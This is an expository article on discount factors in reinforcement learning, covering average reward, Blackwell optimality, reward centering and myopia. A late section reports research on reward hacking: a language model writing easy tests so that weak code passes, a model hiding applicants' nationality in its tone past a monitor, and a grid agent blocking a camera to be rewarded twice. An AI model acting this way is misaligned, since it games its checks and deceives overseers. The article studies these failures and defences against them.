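Average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often, so a policy that wastes its first thousand steps can score as well as one that doesn't. In an episodic task modeled as ending in a state that gives 0 reward forever, every policy has an average reward of 0.

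Dewanto and Gallagher conclude that maximizing average reward directly is worthwhile, above all in tasks where the agent keeps returning to every state under any policy. In those tasks, average reward distinguishes between policies as finely as any of the criteria they compare. They grant that discounting has three advantages: its Bellman update is a contraction, it makes some estimates less noisy, and its theory holds however the states are connected. But they think other techniques can make up for losing these advantages.

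One proposal for episodic tasks is to link the end of each episode to the start of the next, which turns the task into a continuing one. On two episodic tasks, average-reward Q-learning with this change reached the same performance as undiscounted Q-learning on the original task, and reached it faster.

The change can alter which policy is best, though. Suppose one policy earns 10 points in an episode of 10 steps and another earns 15 in 20 steps, counting the restart. The second earns more per episode but less per step. This conflict does not arise in tasks where the agent loses a point for every extra move, like their grid navigation task, since short episodes are best by both measures.

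### How close to 1 must γ be?

In the loop example, going right is best for every γ above 0.841. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a policy that stays optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy is called *Blackwell optimal*, and it also maximizes average reward.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. The value of a policy in a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between the values of two policies. This difference is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points. Because there are finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, there is some γ below 1 above which no two of their values cross, so their ranking in each state stays the same.

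They define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal:

$$\gamma_{\text{bw}}=\inf\{\gamma\in[0,1) : \Pi^*_{\gamma'}=\Pi^*_{\text{bw}}\ \text{ for all } \gamma'\in(\gamma,1)\}$$

Here Π\* with a subscript γ′ is the set of optimal policies at that discount factor, and Π\* with the subscript bw is the set of Blackwell-optimal policies. One of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples shows why the word "every" matters. An agent chooses once among three actions. The first pays 1 immediately. The second pays 6 after one step and −8 after two, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ². The third pays 8/3 and −16/9 at the same two steps. The first action is best up to γ = 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again from 1/2 onwards. But at exactly γ = 3/4 the third action is also worth 1, so an agent with that γ might choose it. The Blackwell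 discount factor is therefore 3/4 rather than 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that the best policy can switch back and forth any number of times as γ rises, so a designer who sees no change between two settings cannot infer that the threshold lies below them.

A designer who knew the threshold could solve a discounted problem with any larger γ and get the best policy for average reward. Naik and colleagues object that the threshold depends on the environment's dynamics, which the agent does not know, and that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. One can still look for an upper bound on the threshold that depends only on simple features of the problem.

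Grand-Clément and Petrik give the first such bound that needs no assumptions about how the states are connected. The bound depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the probabilities. For the two loops, which have nine states and rewards of at most 2, it guarantees the right choice once γ is within about 10⁻¹³² of 1, while the true threshold is 0.841.

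Later bounds are much tighter. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, improved the general bound and added bounds for criteria between average reward and Blackwell optimality. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improved them again by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. With n states, whole-number rewards of size at most W, and probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, they prove that

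$$\frac{1-\gamma_{\text{bw}}}{\gamma_{\text{bw}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{4WM^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor}}$$

For the two loops, this guarantees the right choice for any γ above 0.9995. If the designer cares only about average reward and actions have deterministic outcomes, another of their bounds lowers that threshold to 0.999. In deterministic problems, the effective horizon needed to maximize average reward grows at most in proportion to W times the cube of the number of states.

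Randomness can make the threshold far higher. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a problem that amounts to a gamble. An agent can wait forever and earn nothing, or it can give up 1 unit of reward to attempt a chain of nine moves. Each move succeeds with probability 1/10, and a failure sends the agent back to the start. After nine successes in a row, the agent reaches a state where it earns a reward of 1 per step forever. Gambling maximizes average reward, but a discounted agent gambles only if its γ is within about a billionth of 1. Each extra move in the chain brings the threshold about ten times closer to 1.

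The same example gives a reason to doubt average reward. The agent loses about a billion, on average, before it wins anything, and average reward ignores this loss because an endless stream of rewards follows. Someone who plans to run the agent for a million steps should prefer that it wait. Few real systems run forever, so average reward is a good objective only if the agent will run for much longer than its actions take to produce their rewards.

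Thresholds in ordinary tasks can be moderate. In a grid navigation task with restarts, Dewanto and Gallagher put the threshold at about 0.83, and Q-learning reached the best average reward sooner with a γ near that value than with higher ones. The threshold moved when they changed the number of states or a constant in the rewards, so a value found on one version of a task may not suit another. A threshold also exists for some restricted sets of policies. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this for tasks of limited length when the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, and notes that any finite collection of such tasks has a common threshold below 1.

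### Learning without a discount factor

An agent can also maximize average reward with no γ at all. Instead of discounting later rewards, it subtracts the average reward from each one. The *differential value* of a state is the expected sum of what remains:

$$\tilde v_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(R_{t+1}-r(\pi))+(R_{t+2}-r(\pi))+\dots \mid S_t=s\big]$$

The surpluses and shortfalls cancel in the long run, so their sum stays finite. If the rewards repeat in a fixed cycle, the running total keeps oscillating, and the differential value is its mean. In the loop example, the best average reward is 0.4 per step, or 2 per trip. Relative to that average, going left brings 1 − 2 = −1 and going right brings 2 − 2 = 0. Right is better by 1, and finding this doesn't require choosing a horizon.

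In practice the agent has to learn the average along with the values. Naik (2024), in *Demystifying Discounting*, sets out differential Q-learning, an algorithm that Wan, Naik and Sutton published in 2021. After each step it calculates an error,

$$\delta = R_{t+1}-\bar R+\max_{a'}Q(S_{t+1},a')-Q(S_t,A_t)$$

and then uses it to correct both the action value and the estimated average reward R̄:

$$Q(S_t,A_t)\leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t)+\alpha\,\delta,\qquad \bar R\leftarrow\bar R+\beta\,\delta$$

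Unlike the ordinary Q-learning update, this one subtracts R̄ from the reward and does not multiply the next estimate by γ. The code is nearly the same, but as Naik notes, the theory differs considerably. Without γ, the update is no longer a contraction, so convergence needs a different proof. The algorithm also keeps a single number for the average reward, which makes sense only if the best attainable average does not depend on where the agent starts.

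### Reward centering

Subtracting the average also helps agents that keep a discount factor. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from an expansion that goes back to Blackwell:

$$v_\pi(s)=\frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}+\tilde v_\pi(s)+e(s)$$

The first term is the same in every state, so it has no bearing on which action is best. The second is the differential value. The third is a remainder that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. As γ rises, the first term therefore swamps the differences that the agent needs to learn. Their illustration is a cycle through states A, B and C that pays 3 on the step from A to B and nothing elsewhere, for an average reward of 1:

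| γ | Ordinary values of A, B, C | Values after subtracting 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

The differential values are 1, −1 and 0. An agent with γ = 0.99 that learns ordinary values has to distinguish values near 100 that differ by only 1 or 2. *Reward centering* subtracts the estimated average reward from each reward without changing the rest of the algorithm, so the agent learns the small numbers in the last column.

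A running mean of the observed rewards is a good enough estimate of the average reward if the agent follows the policy it is learning about. A Q-learning agent often doesn't, because it explores while it estimates the values of the best actions. In a test with seven states, the policy under evaluation had an average reward of 0.25, but the agent followed a different policy and its running mean settled at about 0.5. Updating the estimate with δ instead, as differential Q-learning does, brought it much closer to 0.25.

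Naik and colleagues compared Q-learning with and without centering on several continuing tasks. In the first, the agent accepts or rejects jobs that arrive at a group of servers, and earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 for an accepted job depending on its priority. Performance fell when γ came close to 1 without centering, but not with it, and for many settings the centered version kept improving up to γ = 1. At γ = 0.999 the typical learned value was 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. The values at lower γ imply an average reward of about 2.7, so the value without centering should have been near 2,700. Q-learning without centering seems to have reached only about half of that when training ended.

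Two control tasks, one with a neural network, showed the same pattern. In a third, catching falling fruit, ordinary Q-learning worked well with a high γ until the researchers subtracted 2 from every reward. That shift does not change which policy is best in a continuing task, but it moves every ordinary value by −2/(1−γ). Centering the rewards removed the shift's effect on learning.

Centering does not carry over to episodic tasks. If an agent gets −1 on every step until it reaches a goal, the average reward is −1, and after centering every reward is 0. All policies then look equally good, including those that never reach the goal.

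Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) ran larger tests in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, using five standard deep learning algorithms on 15 tasks with simulated robots and six based on Atari games. All five algorithms did poorly with a high γ. Centering improved performance on many tasks and preserved it on the others. Long-run performance still declined as γ approached 1, but much less sharply than without centering. Wan and colleagues therefore still recommend tuning γ, especially on complex tasks.

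Continuing tasks are difficult partly for reasons unrelated to γ. On three of the five robot tasks without resets, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most runs. Adding occasional random resets often improved performance greatly, partly because the resets freed robots that had become stuck.

Wan and colleagues list four papers from 2021 to 2024 that adapted popular deep learning algorithms to maximize average reward and reported better results than the discounted versions on simulated-robot tasks. Every algorithm in their own study used a discount factor, so the study doesn't show whether agents without one would avoid the remaining decline.

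### Choosing γ from the accuracy required

A designer who wants a high average reward can also use a discounted algorithm and calculate a suitable γ. If a small loss is acceptable, γ need not reach the Blackwell discount factor. Dewanto and Gallagher cite Jin and Sidford's 2021 proof that a nearly optimal policy for a discounted problem is also nearly optimal for average reward, if γ suits the required accuracy and a property of the environment. Zurek and Chen (2024) use the *span*, H, as that property. It is the difference between the highest and lowest differential values under the best policy.

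The averaging identity gives a short proof of a simple version. Let r\* be the best average reward, and assume that the policy achieving it does so from every state. Its discounted value in a state is r\*/(1−γ), plus the state's differential value, minus a weighted average of the differential values of later states. The last two terms differ by at most H, so the discounted value is at least r\*/(1−γ) − H everywhere. The discounted-optimal policy π does at least as well in every state. Averaging its values over the states that it visits therefore gives

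$$\frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}\ge\frac{r^*}{1-\gamma}-H,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r(\pi)\ge r^*-(1-\gamma)H$$

To lose at most ε per step, it is enough to set γ = 1 − ε/H, which gives an effective horizon of H/ε. Here γ depends on the accuracy the designer wants, so it is a setting of the learner.

For the two loops, the differential values under the best policy run from −2.4, just after a wrong turn to the left, to 0.8, just before the reward of 2, so H is 3.2. The loops differ by 0.2 per step, so any γ above 1 − 0.2/3.2 = 0.9375 guarantees that the agent goes right. This bound is much closer to the true threshold of 0.841 than the general bounds are, but it requires knowing H, which a designer seldom does in advance. In the nine-move gamble, H is about two billion, so even a tolerance of 0.1 per step requires an effective horizon of about twenty billion steps.

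## Myopia: what a short horizon gives up

In the two-loop example, an agent with γ = 0.8 keeps choosing the loop that gives half as much reward. This is *myopia*, in which an agent's guidance discount gives late rewards too little weight, so it chooses actions that are worse by the measure people judge it on. Whether a guidance discount causes myopia depends on how it compares with the evaluation discount.

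Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 10 points after 50 steps. The later reward has the higher discounted value only if 10γ⁵⁰ is more than 1, so γ must exceed about 0.955. With γ = 0.95, the 10 points are worth 0.77, and the agent takes the single point. With γ = 0.96, they are worth 1.30, and it waits. If people score the agent on total points, the agent with γ = 0.95 gives up 9 points. But if the task has a 5% chance of stopping after each step, the evaluation discount is also 0.95, so taking the single point is correct and the agent isn't myopic.

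Two other things are easy to mistake for myopia. One is the practice of cutting returns off after n steps. Many algorithms add up only the next n rewards and use a value estimate V for everything after them:

$$R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}R_{t+n}+\gamma^n V(S_{t+n})$$

With n = 5 and γ = 0.99, the agent can still learn to wait 50 steps for the 10 points, because their value reaches the target through the last term. Cutting off the return makes the agent short-sighted only if the algorithm drops that term. Short training episodes are harmless for the same reason. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that Q-learning can learn the best policy for an endless discounted sum from 12-step episodes, if the episodes cover every state and action and the algorithm bootstraps from the last state as usual instead of treating it as the end of the task.

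Poor exploration can also lead an agent to take the single point. Even an agent with γ = 0.999 will do this if it has never found the 10 points, and raising γ further won't help. In a small problem, one can identify the cause by computing the best policy for the guidance discount exactly. If that policy waits for the 10 points and the trained agent doesn't, the problem is in the learning.

### The worst case

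With an exact model, the loss from a short horizon has a simple upper limit. Assume that all rewards lie between 0 and R_max and that the guidance discount γ is at most the evaluation discount. Let π\* be the best policy under the evaluation discount and π the best policy under γ. Then in every state

$$V^{\pi^*}_{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}\;\le\;V^{\pi^*}_{\gamma}+B\;\le\;V^{\pi}_{\gamma}+B\;\le\;V^{\pi}_{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}+B$$

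where

$$B=\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)R_{\max}=\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max}$$

The first inequality holds because lowering the discount factor reduces a policy's value by at most B, the amount lost by a policy that earns R_max on every step. The second holds because π is the best policy under γ. The third holds because raising the discount factor gives later rewards more weight, which cannot reduce a sum of non-negative rewards. Together, the inequalities show that the loss is at most B, the largest reward times the difference between the two effective horizons.

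Jiang and colleagues use this limit as one part of their theorem on planning with estimated models. For an evaluation discount of 0.99, a guidance discount of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the limit is 100 − 10 = 90. This is a weak guarantee, since no policy can be worth more than 100. With an evaluation discount of 1, the limit is infinite and guarantees nothing.

A better proof cannot improve the guarantee much without further assumptions. Suppose an agent has to choose once between two paths. The first gives a reward of 1 on each of the next seven steps and then nothing. The second gives nothing for seven steps and then a reward of 1 on every step forever. With γ = 0.9 the paths are worth 5.2 and 4.8, so the agent takes the first. Under the evaluation discount of 0.99 they are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so the agent loses 86.4 by its choice.

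### How the task limits the loss

A short horizon loses less in most tasks than in this one. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for properties of a problem that keep the loss small when the model is exact. Two of these properties together give a useful bound on the loss, which Lefebvre and Durand (2024) restate in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*.

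The *value-function variation*, κ, is the difference in value between the best and worst states, where values are computed with the guidance discount and the policy that is optimal for it. If κ is small, it hardly matters which state the agent ends up in. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, κ is at most R_max/(1−γ).

The *action variation*, δ, measures how much the choice of action can change the next state. For two actions in the same state, one takes the difference in the probability of each possible next state and adds up the sizes of these differences. If one action leads to states X and Y with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and another leads to them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, the sum is 0.2. The action variation is the largest such sum anywhere in the problem. It runs from 0, when actions have no influence on the next state, to 2, when two actions lead to entirely different states.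 The bound is

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{(\delta/2)\,\kappa\,(\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma)}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})\,\big(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}(1-\delta/2)\big)}$$

The bound comes from comparing a far-sighted and a short-sighted agent that start in the same state and whose random transitions are matched as closely as possible. On each step, they stay together with probability at least 1 − δ/2. When they separate, the short-sighted agent may be in a worse state, but by no more than κ. The bound sums this possible disadvantage over all future steps.

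When δ and κ are both at their maximum, the bound equals the general limit, which is 90 in the example above. Lowering κ from 10 to 1 reduces the bound to 9. Lowering δ has less effect. With κ = 1, the bound is still 8.3 at δ = 0.2 and 4.5 at δ = 0.02, because even a small chance of parting adds up over an effective horizon of 100 steps.

At δ = 0 the loss is zero, even with γ = 0, because the same states follow whatever the agent does. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, give the example of a recommender system in which the current recommendation doesn't affect later ones. Its designers can treat each recommendation as a separate decision, a setting known as a contextual bandit. A low γ can also be enough when actions affect later states, if the action that is better immediately is also better in the long run. Lefebvre and Durand describe such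 problems as needing no trade-off over time and having a low Blackwell discount factor.

The action variation misses these cases because it compares all pairs of actions, including those that neither policy would choose. Lefebvre and Durand tighten the bound by comparing actions only where the two policies disagree. For the two loops, with discounts of 0.99 and 0.9, the general bound is 180, the structural bound is about 25, and the tightened bound is zero, which is the actual loss. But calculating the tightened bound requires knowing both policies, and anyone who knows both can measure the loss directly. These bounds are more useful for explaining why a short horizon is harmless in some tasks than for choosing γ.

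### Deciding again at every step

In the example with a loss of 86.4, the agent makes one choice and can never revise it. Agents usually choose again after every step, and their horizon moves forward one step each time. Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019) argue in *General non-linear Bellman equations* that somewhat myopic behaviour is therefore not necessarily much worse than the best far-sighted behaviour, and that it can be substantially easier to learn. They offer this as an intuition and don't test it.

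The intuition holds if the early mistake leaves the later reward within reach. Suppose the single point lies a few steps off the route to the 10 points, and taking it doesn't make the 10 disappear. An agent with γ = 0.9 collects the point first and then turns to the 10, which are worth only 0.05 from 50 steps away. If the agent's values are exact, that is enough to set its direction, and from ten steps away the same reward is worth 3.5. The agent gets all 11 points, though the detour slightly delays the 10.

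Chances to decide again do not help a short-horizon agent when the waiting time begins only once it acts. If an agent with γ = 0.95 must give up 1 point to receive 10 points 50 steps later, it declines, since the 10 points are worth only 0.77 to it now. On the next step the reward is still 50 steps away, so it declines again. Likewise, the agent in the two-loop example returns to the junction every five steps and takes the wrong turn each time. Deciding again keeps an agent from missing rewards that are merely far away, but it does not help the agent accept a loss now for a larger reward later, or avoid a choice that it cannot undo.

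### Three tasks scored over 12 steps

When the score is a discounted sum and the model is exact, lowering the guidance discount can never improve the score. This no longer holds when the score is an undiscounted total over a fixed number of steps. Van Seijen and colleagues used small grid tasks to study how γ affects the metric gap in this setting, which is the score an agent loses even if it optimizes its discounted sum perfectly. They computed the best policies exactly, so the results contain no errors from learning.

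In three of these tasks, the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, and its score is the total reward over 12 steps.

- In the first task, the agent has to accept a small penalty to reach a large reward later. High discount factors do better. This is ordinary myopia.
- In the second task, there is a large object and a small one. With a high γ, the agent goes for the large object first, which makes the whole route longer, and it runs out of time before it reaches the small one. With a low γ, it goes to the small object first and collects both in time.
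- In the third task, wind pushes the agent to the left 40% of the time, and a bad object lies nearby. The agent can risk being blown into it or take a longer detour. An intermediate γ does best, but no γ reaches the best possible score, because the best action depends on how many steps remain.

A made-up example shows how the second result can happen. The small object is worth 1 and is 4 steps from the start, the large one is worth 2 and is 6 steps from the start, and the two are 8 steps apart. If the agent goes to the small object first, it collects its rewards on steps 4 and 12. If it goes to the large one first, it collects them on steps 6 and 14. With γ = 0.99, the two routes have discounted values of 2.76 and 2.78, so the agent goes to the large object first. It scores only 2 because scoring stops before it reaches the small object on step 14. With γ = 0.7, the values are 0.38 and 0.35,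 so the agent goes to the small object first and scores 3.

Here the agent with the lower γ does better, although neither agent has made an error in learning or planning. Both are solving a slightly wrong problem because the discounted sum has no deadline, and the lower γ happens to lead to the right route. A higher γ brings the discounted sum closer to a plain sum over an endless future, but the score is a plain sum over 12 steps. The effect can also occur without a fixed time limit. Van Seijen and colleagues report a similar result for the second task when the score is the number of steps the agent needs to collect everything.

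van Seijen and colleagues conclude that the best discount factor can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the task. They designed the tasks to bring out the differences, so the results establish that a low γ can win without any learning error but not how often this happens in practice. They also matter for reading benchmark results. When a lower γ raises an undiscounted score, the cause may be easier learning, but it may also be that the policy it favours suits the scoring rule better.

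### Short horizons on purpose

Designers sometimes want an agent to be short-sighted because they don't trust the reward. An agent that plans far ahead can find long sequences of actions that earn a lot of reward without doing what the designers intended, which is a form of *reward hacking*.

One example comes from tractography, the reconstruction of nerve pathways in the brain's white matter from MRI scans. The agent traces a pathway step by step, and each step receives more reward the more closely it aligns with the local direction of the fibres and with the previous step. The tracing ends when the agent leaves the white matter. Because every step adds reward, a longer path collects more in total even if no such pathway exists. According to Théberge, Descoteaux and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography*, agents may loop around inside the white matter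 to avoid reaching its edge. They lose some reward while turning, because they stop following the fibres, but make up for it on the way back.

Théberge and colleagues suggest that when γ is low, the loss during the turn can be enough to deter an agent from turning round. For illustration, suppose that an agent can take a last step worth 1 and finish, or spend five steps turning for no reward and then earn 1 per step for a long time. Turning is worth about γ⁵/(1−γ), which is 0.06 at γ = 0.5, so the agent finishes, and 3.0 at γ = 0.85, so it turns round.

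The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers chose settings by how many traced paths connected regions that really are connected, and this search selected a γ between 0.5 and 0.85 for most agents. They did not measure whether agents with a lower γ loop less. In earlier work, by contrast, their group found that a higher γ generally gave more valid connections, but they considered no value below 0.85 and examined the effect of γ for only one algorithm.

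A low γ is also a blunt remedy, since it removes useful foresight along with the harmful kind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some of the useful kind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training algorithm optimizes each action only for the reward that it receives at that step, as with γ = 0. Part of this reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

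$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[\,r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval. In the ordinary Bellman equation, the second term is the discounted value of the next state, which the agent learns from what happens. In MONA, the overseer predicts that value without seeing the consequences. If the prediction were perfect, the agent would learn the best policy for the original task. If the overseer instead rated each action by what an expert could achieve afterwards, the agent would do at least as well as that expert.

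MONA targets *multi-step* reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. A step that only prepares a later hack earns no extra reward unless the overseer approves of it. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods.

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then code that earned reward for passing them. A second model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, then poor code that passed them. It earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act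 as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much MONA would help in normal use.

The second environment was a loan decision in two steps. The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's accuracy fell sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected, and it scored about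 as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summaries, but it seems to have had little to do with how the model passed that information on. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty in one experiment, the ordinarily trained model still hid the nationality in its tone. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training, and the long horizon gave it an incentive to pass the information on.

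The third environment was a grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect the reward twice. Agents that optimized over a longer horizon learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent could do the task without learning to block the camera.

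For these intermediate cases, Farquhar and colleagues prefer a cut-off after a fixed number of steps to a discount factor. A cut-off gives nearby rewards their full weight and rewards beyond it none, which a discount factor cannot do. However, adjusting either kind of horizon is not a reliable way to control performance or safety. In one of their constructed examples, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the right path and earns 91, the best possible total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

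MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected test answers. It also depends on the overseer not using real outcomes. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the agent learned to influence that copy, and the hidden signals returned. And because an overseer cannot approve of a good plan that they don't understand, the method rules out some excellent strategies along with the harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for later systems whose plans people can no longer check, and did not recommend it for those of early 2025.

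### Long-run effects at γ = 0

Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, because something outside the learning algorithm may still select for long-run results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step than cooperating, but cooperating adds 1 to the next step's reward. Steady cooperation earns 0 per step and steady defection earns −0.5. Cooperating increases the discounted return only if γ is above 0.5, so an agent with γ = 0 should defect.

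A simple policy-gradient algorithm with γ = 0 learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method for tuning settings automatically. It trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each learned with γ = 0. Agents that happened to cooperate collected more reward over time, so population-based training copied them.

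This happened even when the outer loop compared the agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now has probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so has a higher reward at the moment of comparison. A similar correlation can bias an algorithm with no outer loop. In three of five runs, plain Q-learning with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent could not observe its previous move and usually repeated it, so its estimate for cooperating came mostly from steps that followed cooperation, and its estimate for defecting mostly from steps that followed defection. This made cooperation look better than it was.

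One remedy is to move the agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's investment benefits whichever agent comes next. This brought cooperation down to near the level without an outer loop in most settings, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made the system's predictions accurate sooner but also made users' interests drift further. Training several agents with γ = 0 and keeping the one with the best long-run results can bring back the behaviour that the short horizon was supposed to prevent, so a designer who relies on γ = 0 has to check how the agents are selected as well as how each one learns.

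## Discounting as a preference for finishing sooner

Many tasks give a single reward at the end, such as when a robot reaches its charging point, a program passes its tests, or a language model answers a problem correctly. Here, a discount factor below 1 makes the agent prefer to finish sooner, even when its horizon is far longer than the task.

### A charge for every step

The discounted value of a reward of 1 that lies T steps ahead is the full reward minus a charge for each step on the way:

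$$\gamma^T = 1-(1-\gamma)\left(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\right)\approx 1-(1-\gamma)\,T$$

The first step lowers the value of success by 1−γ, and each later step lowers it by slightly less than the one before. The approximation on the right subtracts 1−γ for every step, so it is accurate only while T is well below the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, success after 10 steps is worth 0.904, and the approximation gives 0.90. After 100 steps, success is worth 0.37, and the approximation gives 0.

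With γ = 1, a robot rewarded only for reaching its charging point gets the same return whether it takes 5 steps or 500, so it has no reason to hurry unless there is a time limit. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on arrival gives a return of about 0.95 for the 5-step route and 0.007 for the 500-step route.

### A quick gamble against a slow certainty

Discounting can also make an agent accept a lower chance of success in order to finish sooner. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, by Ayoub and colleagues, gives an example with three policies. The first always succeeds, taking two steps half the time and three steps the other half. The second also always succeeds, but takes three steps 75% of the time. The third takes one step and succeeds 90% of the time.

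With γ = 1, the first two policies tie. With γ between about 0.932 and 1, the first is best, because discounting breaks the tie in favour of the faster policy. Below about 0.932, the gamble is best. At γ = 0.9, for example, the gamble is worth 0.81 and the first policy is worth 0.77.

This differs from the myopia in the earlier examples, where discounting reduced a late reward to almost nothing. At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is ten steps, and the goal is at most three steps away. The agent gives the certain success most of its undiscounted value and still prefers the gamble, which saves a step or two. Someone who cares only about the chance of success will call that a mistake, but someone who also cares about finishing sooner may agree with the agent.

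An agent can still prefer to finish sooner when its effective horizon is much longer than the task. If one route succeeds 99% of the time after 10 steps and another always succeeds after 12, the agent takes the certain route only if γ² is more than 0.99. For this 12-step task, γ must therefore be above about 0.995, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 200 steps.

Ayoub and colleagues work out what happens as γ approaches 1. Let p be a policy's probability of success, L the average step on which its successful attempts end, and H the maximum number of steps. Its discounted return is

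$$J_\gamma = p\,\big[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big] + \text{remainder},\qquad |\text{remainder}|\le \tfrac12 (H-1)(H-2)(1-\gamma)^2$$

When γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the one with the highest p, and L matters only between policies with the same p. They prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy, which stays optimal as γ approaches 1, has the highest possible success rate and, among the policies with that rate, the shortest successful attempts. They conclude that, up to a point, accuracy and brevity do not conflict.

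The theorem applies to the best available policy when γ is above the Blackwell discount factor. For a language model, each possible text is a separate state, and with so many states the explicit bound on that factor is far too close to 1 to be useful in practice.

### Shorter crossings in Freeway

In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road as many times as possible before time runs out. In *Fast and Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Pixels via Non-Parametric Value Approximation*, Long, Blair and van Hoof (2022) trained an agent on Freeway and 25 other games. The agent stores the returns that followed earlier screens and values a new screen by averaging the returns stored for similar ones, without using a neural network.

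They note that γ = 1 would seem appropriate, since total reward is the real objective, but they found 0.99 to be the best setting overall. The effect of γ was clearest in Freeway, where heavier discounting significantly raised the final score. They think that with little discounting, the agent keeps repeating the first route it finds across the road, however slow, while heavier discounting pushes it towards shorter crossings, so it fits more of them into the time limit. This is plausible, but they give no crossing times to support it.

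The undiscounted score also rewards speed in this game because of the time limit, but an agent may need a lower γ to learn to be fast. If a game lasts 2,000 decisions, crossings of 80 steps give 25 points and crossings of 100 steps give 20. But speeding up one crossing by 20 steps gains only a quarter of a crossing by the end of the game, which is hard to detect in a total of about 25. With γ = 0.99, the next point alone is worth 0.45 from 80 steps away and 0.37 from 100, so the agent can learn the benefit of a faster route from a single crossing. On this account, the discount helps the agent learn behavior that the score already rewards.

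### Why language models usually train with γ = 1

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is usually an action and the text so far is the state. For a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

That reward may arrive after thousands of tokens. With γ = 0.99, a reward 10,000 tokens ahead is multiplied by about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even with γ = 0.999, the multiplier is only about 0.00005. The opening tokens, in which the model chooses its approach, would get almost no credit for a correct answer.

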